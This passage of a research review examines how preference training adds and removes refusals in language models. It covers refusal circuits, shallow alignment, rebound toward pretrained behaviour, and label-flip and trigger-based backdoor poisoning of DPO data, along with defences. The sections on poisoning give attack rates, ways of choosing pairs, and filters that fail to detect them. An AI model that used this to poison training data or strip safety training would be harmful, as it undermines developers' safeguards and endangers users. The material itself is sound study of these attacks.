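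How well one direction works also seems to depend on the behavior. Jafari and colleagues used DPO to train small adapters that steer a model toward many concepts, and compared the shifts with fixed steering vectors for 150 concepts. The shifts matched the vectors more closely for broad changes, such as switching language or output format, than for changes that depend on context, such as how the model frames an argument. Refusal might belong in either group, because it is a broad change in the form of an answer, but the model should refuse only when a request is harmful.

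*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of refusal, shows that a preference loss can also train a steering vector directly, but ordinary DPO can change far more than one vector.

### Refusal circuits under three training methods

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trace research on refusal in chat models to a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues, which described refusal as a single direction in a model's activations. Later papers found several independent directions. Most of this work examined finished chat models, so it could not show how the training method affects the way a model refuses.

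Nguyen and colleagues trained three base models to refuse, using three methods: SFT, SFT on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO. They then patched activations between harmful and harmless prompts to find each model's refusal circuit, the set of components that produces the refusal. The table summarizes the components with notable effects. Positive numbers mean a component promotes refusal, and negative numbers mean it works against refusal.

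| Model | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | One attention head dominates (−0.33) | Last feed-forward layer dominates (+0.90) | Spread over feed-forward layers |
| Gemma 2 9B | Spread evenly over components | Uneven, mostly feed-forward layers (−0.44 to +0.25) | Spread evenly over components |
| Qwen3 8B | Late feed-forward layers | One feed-forward layer works against refusal (−0.36) | Late feed-forward layers (up to +0.48) |

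The same behavior can therefore have different internal causes, depending on both the model and the training. The researchers also compared the directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts after each type of training. In all three models, the SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning.

Nguyen and colleagues found that late layers had the largest effects on refusal under every method. This is the kind of causal evidence that Zhang and colleagues' logit-lens reading of Gemma 2 lacked, although Nguyen and colleagues patched versions they had trained themselves, not Google's chat model.

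Their steering tests show that refusal is easier to separate from other abilities in some models than in others. When the researchers added a refusal vector to Gemma 2, its score on a general knowledge test stayed roughly the same. The same intervention in the SFT version of Llama 3.1 lowered the score from 35.5% to 16.5%, and a stronger one lowered it to zero. If refusal were a clean offset in Llama, changing it should not have lowered the score so much. But the vector may have been a poor match for the model's own refusal mechanism, so this result doesn't rule out a subtler shift.

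The comparison of methods has a serious weakness. Nguyen and colleagues say they held the training data fixed, but both kinds of SFT used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO used 11,179 prompts that apparently all came from a safety dataset. ORPO reduced Gemma 2's attack success rate on one benchmark to 0%, compared with 31% for SFT, but some of that advantage may come from the larger share of safety data. Some of the internal differences between the models may also come from the data. The ranking of components in Gemma 2 was also unstable for SFT and ORPO when the researchers resampled their prompts.

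The study gives a reason not to assume that an offset found in one model, after one kind of training, exists in another, though it tested neither DPO nor the removal of refusals. A released chat model has usually gone through several kinds of training, and each may have changed how it refuses in a different way.

### The first few tokens

An answer usually becomes a refusal or a compliant reply within its first few words. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that safety training is concentrated in those words (*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, 2025). Yang and colleagues summarize the result by saying that aligned models differ from unaligned ones mainly in the probabilities of the first few output tokens. Nguyen and colleagues credit the same paper with defining "shallow" safety alignment, meaning defenses that reach only a few tokens into an answer.

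A model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so the first few can determine the rest of the answer. An apology is likely to be followed by a reason for declining, and a compliant opening by further compliance. If safety training has barely changed the later probabilities, little prevents the model from continuing to comply once it has started. In the extreme case, the safety-trained model differs from the base model only in the opening. If it refuses 99% of the time, its log-odds of refusing are 4.6, and lowering them by 4.6 at the opening would reduce the refusal rate to 50%, however long the answers are.

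This finding concerns positions in the answer, while the offset account concerns activations inside the network, but they fit together well. The single-direction derivation is exact at the first token where two answers differ, and in a safety pair the refusal and the harmful answer often differ from the very start. The steering account may therefore be most accurate where safety training has most of its effect, although none of these papers tested this.

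DPO does not have to use this shortcut, because its loss adds up changes over the whole answer. Training on reversed pairs could therefore make the later parts of refusals less probable without affecting their first words. It would then fail to remove refusals, much as DPO may have failed to teach the small Brazilian Portuguese model to refuse.

Removing the opening refusal may also not be enough to produce a harmful answer. Gemma 2 still answered most of Zhang and colleagues' harmful questions safely after DPO had weakened its opening apology. Either DPO had not changed the opening enough, or some of the model's safety depends on later parts of the answer.

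### From a small offset to a cheap reversal

The offset account makes it plausible that safety training can be reversed with little training, because an attacker does not have to teach the model anything new. But Lee and colleagues did not show this for training on reversed pairs. They edited weights by hand, after using a probe to find which neurons to change. Training on reversed pairs has no probe to guide it and relies on the gradient instead. Reversing the labels reverses the gradient's direction, so at least at first it points towards undoing the safety training.

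Toxicity in GPT-2 is also a much simpler behavior than harmful help from a chat model. A swear word is one or two tokens long, and a single value vector can make it more likely. Useful instructions for a crime run to many sentences and draw on knowledge from across the network, so there may be no small group of neurons to amplify. GPT-2 medium was not a chat model and had no trained refusals. The toxic text that returned was itself the harmful output, whereas a chat model that stops refusing might still give an evasive or wrong answer.

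Some evidence from chat models also suggests that safety training is easy to break. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wei, Huang and colleagues in which removing about 3% of a model's parameters, carefully selected, undid its safety training. Nguyen and colleagues cite another study in which 5% of neurons accounted for more than 90% of the effect of safety training. Both studies suggest that refusals depend on a small part of the network. That would be a more concentrated mechanism than the one Yang and colleagues found for toxicity, so the studies are weaker evidence for a widespread offset.

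A direct test would measure how activations shift when safety training teaches a model to refuse, and again when reversed pairs remove the refusals. If the second run cancels the offset, the two shifts should point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity close to −1. If reversed pairs instead create a new route to compliance, the shifts could be almost unrelated even though the refusal rate returns to its old level. The same measurement on harmful pairs would show whether they work the same way. Lee, Yang and Raina and their colleagues all trained only in the safe or preferred direction, so their results cannot distinguish these possibilities.

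Even if the offset is confirmed, it would only partly explain how little data and computing it can take to remove safety training. Lee and colleagues' DPO run on GPT-2 took about 6,700 pairs to converge. If undoing the offset means moving the activations back the same distance in similar steps, it should take roughly as many reversed pairs. An offset can therefore explain why removing safety training takes far less data and computing than teaching a model the harmful ability from scratch, but not why removal can take far less than the safety training itself. The pull of pretraining is one possible explanation for that difference.

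## Why a small dataset can outweigh a larger one

The offset account does not explain why removing safety training has sometimes taken far less data and computing than adding it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behavior they learned in pretraining, much as a stretched spring returns to its resting length. They call this tendency elasticity and attribute it to the enormous amount of pretraining data. Experiments give some support for a return to earlier behavior, but the theorem behind the idea does not explain why this happens.

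### Inverse alignment and elasticity

Inverse alignment means using a small dataset to return an aligned model to roughly how it behaved before alignment. In symbols,

$$
p_{\theta_0} \xrightarrow{\;\mathcal{D}_a\;} p_{\theta_1} \xrightarrow{\;\mathcal{D}_b\;} p_{\theta_0'}, \qquad |\mathcal{D}_b| \ll |\mathcal{D}_a|, \qquad \rho(p_{\theta_0'},\, p_{\theta_0}) \le \epsilon .
$$

Training on the alignment data $\mathcal{D}_a$ turns the original model $p_{\theta_0}$ into the aligned model $p_{\theta_1}$. Training on the much smaller dataset $\mathcal{D}_b$ then produces $p_{\theta_0'}$, whose distance $\rho$ from the original model is at most $\epsilon$. A model is elastic with respect to $\mathcal{D}_a$ if some simple procedure and some small dataset can bring the aligned model back this close to the original.

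Under this definition, a model is elastic if a small amount of data can return it close to its starting point, whatever the cause. A model that becomes more harmful than the original does not qualify.

### The compression argument

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. A token with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. The usual training loss is the same quantity up to a constant factor. The average number of bits per token therefore measures how well a model fits a dataset.

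Ji and colleagues represent each dataset as a tree in which every path is a possible answer and each branch's weight is the share of answers that follow it. A model of limited size learns only the top layers of the tree. If it trains on several pooled datasets, it learns the average of their branch weights, with each dataset counted in proportion to its size.

The theorem concerns three datasets: a huge one (pretraining), a small one (alignment) and a tiny one (the new training). The first is $k$ times as large as the second, and the third is $l$ times as large as the second, with $k$ very large and $l$ very small. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are the model's normalized compression rates on the first two datasets, then

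$$
\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),
$$

where $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". As the new dataset grows, the fit to the alignment data changes about $k$ times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

A simpler case shows where such a factor can come from. Suppose the pool contains 99,000 compliant answers from pretraining and 1,000 refusals from alignment, and someone adds 100 more compliant answers. The log probability of refusing falls by 0.001, while the log probability of complying rises by 0.00001. The first change is about 99 times as large as the second, which matches the ratio of compliant answers to refusals in the original pool.

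The proof assumes that all text consists of binary tokens, that larger models learn deeper trees, and that the datasets are independent. It also assumes that the weights in every dataset follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few answers carry much of the weight. Ji and colleagues call this last assumption their main theoretical limitation.

The assumption that old and new data are pooled in training seems more damaging. In the example, the model refuses 1% of the time before the new data is added and 0.999% afterwards, so it was never aligned and hardly changed. Real alignment works because it comes after pretraining, when the pretraining data is no longer in the loss. Harmful fine-tuning works for the same reason, since it comes later still. A small dataset can outweigh a larger one by coming last, and an analysis that pools the data leaves this out.

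The theorem also compares two rates of change without showing that either is large. In the proof's formula, the rate for the alignment data shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/k$. More pretraining should therefore make alignment less sensitive to new data in absolute terms, but the experiments found the opposite.

The signs are also inconsistent. Ji and colleagues define the normalized rate so that a higher value means a better fit, but in the next sentence they treat a lower value as better. In the theorem both rates rise, so by the definition the new data improves the fit to both datasets. The proof also drops a term as large as those it keeps. If we restore it, the fit to the pretraining data gets slightly worse, and the fit to the alignment data improves about $k$ times as fast as the other worsens. The factor of $k$ remains, but the result no longer implies that new training weakens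 alignment.

### Experiments on resistance

The experiments do not depend on the theorem. Ji and colleagues divide elasticity into resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behavior, and rebound, an aligned model's tendency to return quickly to that behavior.

The experiment on resistance used three pretrained Llama models, each fine-tuned by imitation and saved at three points along the way. Every snapshot produced answers for the next stage, in which earlier snapshots were trained on later ones' answers (forward) and later snapshots on earlier ones' answers (inverse). The table gives the training losses for the first and last snapshots.

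| Model | General instructions: inverse / forward | Truthful answers: inverse / forward | Safe answers: inverse / forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.167 / 0.235 | 0.201 / 0.254 | 0.285 / 0.288 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.184 / 0.235 | 0.183 / 0.243 | 0.246 / 0.261 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.234 / 0.259 | 0.239 / 0.290 | 0.228 / 0.271 |

The inverse loss was lower here and in all 18 comparisons between neighboring snapshots, but the gap for Llama 2 7B on safe answers was only about 1%.

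A lower loss is also weak evidence that a model is easier to move. The two directions used different texts, and if the earlier snapshots wrote more predictable answers, the inverse loss would be lower even without resistance. Testing both models on both sets of answers before training would have helped distinguish resistance from predictability.

### Experiments on rebound

To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues first trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 "positive" examples, either favorable movie reviews or safe answers. They then trained each version on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models with more positive training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The scores fell steeply at first and then leveled off, which the researchers interpret as rebound followed by resistance near the pretrained state.

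A tendency to return to pretrained behavior could explain the steep fall and the leveling off. It doesn't explain why the models with more positive training ended up worse, because models returning to the same behavior should end up with similar results. Perhaps the positive training also made the models better at learning from that kind of text, including negative versions of it.

The effect grew with model size and with the amount of pretraining. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones fell faster at first and more slowly later, and a 72-billion-parameter model also showed the effect. The same trend appeared in snapshots of TinyLlama taken after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, and in earlier snapshots taken at 0.1 to 1 trillion. However, larger and better-trained models may simply learn faster from any new data, so their faster initial fall doesn't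 necessarily mean that the pull is stronger.

One follow-up used DPO with the negative text as the chosen answer and the positive text as the rejected answer. It showed the same pattern and the same effects of model size and pretraining. This setup is close to training on reversed pairs, but the experiment covered only the tone of movie reviews, and the original positive training used SFT rather than DPO. Another follow-up trained on negative text first and positive text second and again found a rebound, so the rebound isn't specific to bad behavior.

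### A pull that does not depend on the size of pretraining

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) also found rebound in both directions. They gave base models basic instruction training, then trained them on safe answers and afterwards on unsafe ones. Safety quickly fell back to its starting level, no matter how long the safety training had lasted. Models trained first on harmful advice and then on good advice returned to their starting level just as readily.

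Their explanation comes from the SFT gradient, which at each token is the model's predicted probabilities minus the target. The target pulls the model toward the new data, while the predictions produce a push against whatever the model currently favors. In the simplest version of the theory, with answers one token long, this push is

$$
F_{\text{rebound}} = -S\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-S)\sum_j b_j^2 ,
$$

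where $S$ is the probability of a safe answer, $a_i$ are the relative probabilities of the different safe answers, and $b_j$ those of the unsafe ones. A negative value pushes the model away from safety.

Suppose the model refuses 90% of the time, always with the same word, and otherwise picks one of ten unsafe words with equal probability. The push is then −0.9 + 0.01, or −0.89. If the model instead spreads its refusals equally over ten words, the push is only −0.09 + 0.01, or −0.08. The formula doesn't include the size of the pretraining data.

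Huang and colleagues tested this by teaching models to refuse with one fixed sentence, ten stock sentences, ordinary varied refusals or refusals in ten writing styles. Among models that started out equally safe, those trained on narrower refusals lost their safety faster. This also happened when the later training used general instructions unrelated to safety. But the researchers took those instructions from the dataset they had used for the initial instruction training, so the models may have been returning to that data rather than to pretraining.

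Reversing safety training does not erase all of its effects. Among versions of Gemma 2 2B whose safety rate had returned to its original level, those with longer safety training still assigned higher probabilities to the old safe answers. In one run, the average log probability per token was −1.376 in the starting model and −1.041 after the longest training and its reversal, which makes each token about 1.4 times as probable on average. The models with longer safety training also relearned safety faster. So two models can behave alike on a safety test but differ in how easily further training changes them.

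### Comparing the three explanations

Loss symmetry, elasticity and the offset account make different predictions, although they can all be partly right.

| | Cost of removing refusals | Effect of unrelated, harmless training | Where a reversal ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss symmetry | Same as adding them, with matching pairs and settings | No particular direction | Wherever training stops |
| Elasticity | Less than adding them | Drift toward pretrained behavior | Near pretrained behavior |
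| Offset | Small weight changes either way | Could disturb the offset | No particular place |

The most direct way to compare how much training it takes to add refusals and to remove them would be to teach a base model to refuse with a set of pairs, then reverse the same pairs and count the steps each way. None of these studies did this for refusals. Attempts to teach a small Brazilian Portuguese model to refuse with DPO failed, which fits the idea of resistance, but SFT succeeded on the same family of models.

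Removing safety training is not always easier than restoring it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned safety-trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models on 100 ordinary instruction examples, and many refusals disappeared. Ten safety examples then brought the attack success rate back to 0%. A small dataset can therefore outweigh a larger one when restoring safety too. The ordinary examples were not designed to remove refusals, so this result doesn't show that restoring safety takes less data than deliberately removing it. Zhang and colleagues found DPO weak at removing safety but generally the best of their six methods at restoring it in Llama 3.1.

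Guo and colleagues also tested the claim that more alignment leads to a larger loss of safety. They trained copies of both models on either 256 or about 10,000 safety examples before the ordinary fine-tuning.

| Model and ordinary dataset | Attack success after fine-tuning: 256 safety examples | About 10,000 safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 71.0% | 64.5% |
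| Qwen 2.5, Alpaca | 72.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, Dolly | 79.6% | 67.8% |

All of them started at 0%, and more safety training led to less damage in every row. The later data was harmless here but unsafe in the rebound experiments, so both results can be true, but the rebound pattern isn't universal.

These losses of safety favor elasticity or the offset account over loss symmetry, which doesn't apply to data without refusals. Choosing between the other two is harder. In one test, Guo and colleagues copied the final layer's activations at the first answer token from the aligned Llama model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusal words over compliant ones. The result is consistent with a small, reversible shift. The ordinary examples also consist of requests followed by helpful answers, so they may teach the model to comply with everything, without any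 pull toward pretraining.

Measuring a fine-tuned model's distance from its pretrained version tests the pull more directly. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 harmless examples, comparing those that produced unusually large gradients with those that produced moderate ones. The large-gradient examples damaged safety more and left both models closer to their pretrained versions and further from their aligned ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, divergence from the pretrained model was 0.51 with large-gradient examples and 0.68 with moderate ones, while divergence from the aligned model was 0.14 and 0.06. The direction of these differences is consistent with elasticity, but this model remained much closer to its aligned version than to its pretrained one.

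*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found no such drift. The researchers pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI, then gave them ordinary post-training. After a further 728 million tokens of harmless fine-tuning, the models' choices in scenarios about AI misconduct generally stayed as they were after post-training. The study didn't measure refusals, which may be less stable.

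### Going beyond pretrained behavior

The same study also fine-tuned its models on narrowly harmful advice. All of them became broadly misaligned, and those pretrained on more text about well-behaved AI were not consistently more resistant. If harmful fine-tuning mainly returned models to their pretrained behavior, the differences in pretraining data should have had a clearer effect.

Fine-tuning can also make a model more harmful than it was after pretraining. In *Vaccine* (2024), a pretrained model without safety training had a harmfulness score of 72.6. Fine-tuning it on data that was 5% harmful raised the score to 82.4. The model had no safety training to lose, so the increase can't have been a rebound to pretrained behavior.

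Reversed preferences can have the same effect because the loss itself gives the model a target. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports an early, accidental example, in which a programming error flipped the sign of the reward during reinforcement learning. The error also flipped the penalty for drifting from natural language, so the model kept writing fluently while it optimized for negative sentiment. The paper calls the result "maximally bad output", which is more extreme than a return to the original model's mixed tone.

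*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports a similar overshoot in a reward model, where training on 1,000 harmful pairs from one subject area inverted the model's preferences in seven others. Merely erasing the earlier training should have left the model with little preference either way, but it learned to prefer the worse answers. The algebra of reversed pairs allows the same overshoot for refusals.

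## When only some of the labels are reversed

The attackers in the preceding experiments controlled the whole training run. But a developer who wants a safe model can also train on reversed pairs unknowingly, when some are mixed in with correct ones. The damage then depends on how many pairs are reversed and what caused the reversals.

Annotators make mistakes and disagree. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, estimates that most real error rates fall between 5% and 20%. A malicious annotator can instead choose which labels to flip. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, consider this arguably the most realistic attack, since annotators usually judge answers they did not write and cannot change. Someone with more access can add new pairs.

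### Random errors

Suppose that a share $\epsilon$ of a developer's safety pairs have swapped labels, and that the model cannot tell which ones. Correct pairs push the margin $z$ up with weight $\sigma(-z)$ and swapped ones push it down with weight $\sigma(z)$, so the average push is

$$
(1-\epsilon)\,\sigma(-z) - \epsilon\,\sigma(z) = 1-\epsilon-\sigma(z).
$$

This is zero when $z = \log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$. The table shows the formula's results, with beta set to 1, for the earlier two-answer example, in which the reference model refuses 10% of the time.

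| Share of labels swapped | Margin at which training settles | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.94 | 68% |
| 20% | 1.39 | 31% |
| 40% | 0.41 | 14% |
| 50% | 0 | 10% |

Random label errors therefore weaken the effect of the safety pairs, but do not reverse it unless more than half of the pairs are mislabeled. A large network may do worse, because it can memorize individual pairs, including the mislabeled ones.

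*Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) reports a similar result for safety training. The experiment flipped between 0% and 40% of the training labels and evaluated the models on clean data. The win rate of models trained with DPO (the share of comparisons in which their answers were judged better) fell markedly as more labels were flipped.

### Chosen flips, with and without a trigger

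Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, tested how deliberately reversed labels affect Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They used 42,537 pairs from Anthropic's public harmlessness data, so these results concern safety. One type of attack only reversed labels, while the other, a backdoor attack, also added a trigger (a fixed piece of text) to the end of each affected prompt. A successful backdoor makes the model respond harmfully when a prompt contains the trigger and normally otherwise.

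The researchers altered either random pairs or pairs they expected to have a large effect. They then had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of answers to 200 test prompts from 1 to 5. These are the backdoor results for Llama 2 after five passes over the data.

| Share of pairs altered | Harm rating, random pairs | Harm rating, chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
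| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Altering 0.5% of the pairs, about 212, did as much harm as altering 4% at random. The paper's headline figure of 0.5% comes from this kind of comparison, but it slightly overstates how effective so few altered pairs are. After two training passes instead of five, the rating at 0.5% was only 2.09. In Mistral, a separate reward model scored the backdoor's effect at 1.62 with 0.5% of pairs altered, 4.57 with 1% and 6.22 with 4%, so altering 0.5% had about a quarter of the effect of altering 4%.

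Without a trigger, the attack needed far more data, even though the researchers chose which pairs to flip. Flipping 25% of the labels, over 10,000 pairs, had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random. By the arithmetic above, flipping 50% at random cancels the training signal rather than reversing it. Pathmanathan and colleagues call an attack on this scale impractical in the real world.

The difference probably arises because an ordinary flipped pair contradicts thousands of correct pairs about similar requests, while no correct pair contains the trigger, so none contradicts the triggered pairs. However, a backdoor attacker must edit prompts as well as labels, and a hired annotator may not have access to the prompts.

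### Why one flip shifts the gradient by a fixed vector

Experiments can test only a few sets of flips. To reason about all possible sets, Yang and colleagues (the researchers who studied label flips, not the group that studied toxicity) analyzed log-linear policies. In such a model, every answer has a fixed list of features $\psi(x,y)$, and training changes only the weights $\theta$ on those features:

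$$
\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot\psi(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\theta\cdot\psi(x,y')}} .
$$

The sum in the denominator is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels from the margin. The gradient of the margin is then $\beta d$, where $d = \psi(x,y_w)-\psi(x,y_l)$ is the difference between the two answers' features. As shown earlier, flipping a label changes the gradient of the loss by the gradient of the margin, so each flip adds the fixed vector $\beta d$ to the loss gradient.

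If $d$ is $(0.6, -0.8)$ and $\beta$ is 0.5, flipping the pair adds $(0.3, -0.4)$ to the gradient throughout training. Keeping the correct pair and adding a reversed copy contributes only $\sigma(z)\,\beta d$, which is half as much when the margin is zero.

Because each flipped pair shifts the gradient by a constant vector, the gradient on the altered data equals the clean gradient plus the sum of these shifts. With a small penalty for moving away from the reference weights, the loss has a single minimum, where the total gradient is zero. A set of flips therefore produces a particular target model if its shifts cancel the clean gradient at that model's weights. If they nearly cancel it, training ends close to the target. Both conditions can be checked without training a model.

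Yang and colleagues confirmed this on 50 comparisons from Reddit, constructed so that flipping seven labels would move the policy to a chosen target. Retraining on the flipped data brought the policy to within 0.012 of the target and 0.224 away from the policy trained on the unflipped labels.

Real language models differ because training also changes their features, so the vector no longer stays fixed. The loss also has no single minimum. If flips cancel the gradient at a target, training could stop there but may never reach it, and a nearly zero gradient at the target no longer guarantees that the trained model is near it. Pathmanathan and colleagues found signs that a pair's influence depends on the model. The 0.5% of pairs they rated most influential overlapped by 22% between Mistral and Gemma and hardly at all between either of them and Llama 2.

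### How many flips an attack needs

In the log-linear case, each flip shifts the gradient by at most $2\beta$, provided every feature vector has norm at most 1. If the clean gradient at the target is $g$, an attack that reaches the target exactly needs at least $\lVert g\rVert/(2\beta)$ flips. Targets where the clean data produce a large gradient therefore take more flips to reach.

Yang and colleagues infer that a smaller beta weakens each flip, so an attacker may need more of them. But in Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments, lowering beta made the models easier to corrupt. The two can be reconciled because the bound treats $g$ as fixed, while the data's contribution to $g$ is proportional to beta. Lowering beta shrinks both that contribution and the effect of each flip, so the formula does not show that a low beta is safer.

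The directions of the shifts matter as well as their lengths. If 100 shifts of length 1 all point the same way, their sum has length 100, but if they are all perpendicular to each other, it has length 10. Yang and colleagues use this to derive conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed. If the conditions aren't met, an attack may still be impossible. The conditions may also be of little use for safety data, because pairs that contrast a standard refusal with a compliant answer probably have similar feature differences, so their shifts would point in similar directions.

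Kusaka and colleagues derived lower and upper bounds on how many labels an attacker must flip to reach a target reward function. Labels affect a model only through its features, so if there are many pairs and few features, many different patterns of flips have the same effect, and some of them need few flips. With a single feature, only one total matters, and the attacker can reach it in whichever way takes the fewest flips. Richer features leave fewer equivalent patterns and raise the minimum number of flips. This is a reason to expect capable models to be harder to steer, but it holds only for fixed features. If training can also change the features, the attacker may need fewer flips. The theory also lets the attacker change labels by fractions and assumes that the developer minimizes the expected loss. Neither is exactly true in practice.

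*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) bounds how many preference pairs an attacker must add, assuming the attacker can write answers with any desired difference in features. Yang and colleagues summarize this number as growing in proportion to the original dataset. In DPO, it also depends on the sizes of the target and reference models' weights. DPO tends to stay closer to the reference model than RLHF does, and this tendency is stronger the further the target is from the reference.

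Pathmanathan and colleagues viewed DPO less favorably. They compared their 0.5% with the roughly 4% that an earlier study needed for a backdoor in RLHF, and suspected that RLHF's separate reward model makes it more robust. Their own random backdoor attacks on DPO also needed about 4%, so the lower figure came from choosing the pairs. According to the paper, choosing pairs in a similar way had not helped against RLHF. The two results are compatible, because planting a backdoor in a neural network is a different attack from moving a log-linear policy as a whole.

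### Losses that allow for wrong labels

If a developer knows the error rate, it is possible to correct the loss for it. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) proposed the following version, where $\ell(z)$ is the ordinary DPO loss:

$$
\ell_{\text{corrected}}(z) = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(z)-\epsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\epsilon} = \ell(z) - \frac{\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}\,z .
$$

The second form follows from the identity $\ell(-z)=\ell(z)+z$. If each label is independently wrong with probability $\epsilon$, the corrected loss has the same average as the ordinary loss on clean labels. It pushes harder in the direction of every label, right or wrong, and relies on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones. At an error rate of 30%, the push at a margin of zero is 2.5 times as strong as in ordinary DPO. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, the denominator is zero.

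*Provably Robust DPO* reports that, on a test of sentiment in generated text, DPO got worse when 40% of labels were wrong, while the corrected loss maintained its performance. With an assumed error rate of zero, the corrected loss is the same as ordinary DPO, so the method does no harm if the developer knows that the data are clean. But if the developer assumes errors that are not there, the correction keeps pushing the margin up however large it already is, and the loss can fall without limit, which would worsen the overfitting of unanimous labels.

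Other methods try to identify doubtful pairs without knowing the error rate. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) gives less weight to pairs whose margins are fragile. It outperformed losses designed for noisy labels, both when labels were flipped at random and when errors favored shorter answers, a systematic bias that can arise unintentionally. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) lost the least performance of the methods it compared when 20% of labels were flipped. Neither noise test measured safety separately. The first measured how well models ranked pairs from a dataset that mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, and the second used a benchmark of general answer quality.

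In the safety experiment with up to 40% of labels flipped, methods that adjust for unreliable data helped, but their results still deteriorated badly at the highest rates. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* got its best results with a variant that also uses an outside reward model. The paper attributes this to a training signal that does not depend on the corrupted labels. The reward model must come from a trustworthy source, since one trained on the same corrupted pairs would protect much less.

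### Does IPO's bounded margin help?

IPO's squared loss pulls the margin toward one half instead of raising it indefinitely. If a share $\epsilon$ of labels are randomly wrong and the model can't distinguish them from the correct ones, the margin that minimizes the loss is $\tfrac12(1-2\epsilon)$. It falls from 0.5 on clean data to 0.3 with 20% of labels wrong and 0.1 with 40%.

IPO's bounded target prevents the model from fitting any single wrong label with unlimited confidence, but it does not correct the average effect of wrong labels. In a log-linear model, flipping a label changes IPO's gradient by a fixed vector, because the losses for the original and flipped labels differ by a constant multiple of the margin. Deliberate flips can therefore add up as they do in DPO. In the sentiment test, *Provably Robust DPO* found that wrong labels significantly hurt IPO's performance. At a given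 beta, the bounded target also limits how strongly the model can learn from correct safety pairs, even when the data is clean.

### Filtering the data

A developer could instead try to find the altered pairs and delete them. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried several filters from image classification on their safety data, with 5% of pairs altered. None of these filters is guaranteed to work for language models.

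One filter flags pairs whose internal representations stand out from the rest, but those of the altered pairs did not. Another groups pairs by their gradients. The groups made up mainly of altered pairs contained only one to five pairs each, so deleting them would have made little difference. Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss also missed most of the altered pairs.

Removing the pairs with the lowest loss worked better. In Mistral, it caught 60% of the altered pairs that had been deliberately selected, perhaps because the model had learned the trigger so well that those pairs had become easy. It failed when the altered pairs had been selected at random. If this filter also removes 10% of the data, about 70% of the pairs it removes are clean, and about 850 altered pairs remain, or 2.2% of the remaining data. In the same model, altering 1% of the pairs had produced almost three-quarters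 of the effect of altering 4%.

The researchers recommend checking the prompts for tampering, which is a more direct defense against triggers than looking for unusual pairs. This check would not detect an attacker who only flips labels, but that attack needed 25% of the data.

### Removing the pairs that could do the most damage

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed a defense against chosen flips that does not try to detect them. Flipping a label reverses the pair's fixed vector but does not change its length, so a developer can calculate how much damage a flip could do without knowing whether the label is correct. The developer picks an upper limit $K$ on the number of flips and removes the $K$ pairs with the longest vectors. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

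The guarantee limits how far the gradient can be from the one on clean, complete data. For hard removal, with $N$ pairs in total, the limit is

$$
\text{bias from removing data} + \frac{K}{N-K}\,\delta ,
$$

where $\delta$ is the length of the longest remaining vector. It covers every possible set of up to $K$ flips, including those chosen by someone who knows about the defense. The guarantee extends to the trained model only for log-linear policies whose weights stay in a bounded region, and the resulting limit can be loose. It also does not promise that the defense will beat ordinary DPO against a particular attack.

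For the main test, the researchers flipped 30% of the labels in 160,000 Reddit comparisons, which they describe as a severe stress test. The table shows how far each policy was from one trained by DPO on clean data, so lower is better. The "penalty" discourages the weights from moving away from the reference model's. WDPO is an earlier method for handling differences between training data and later use.

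| Method | No flips | Random flips | Flips of the highest-impact pairs | Flips aimed at a target policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Hard removal | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Hard removal with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
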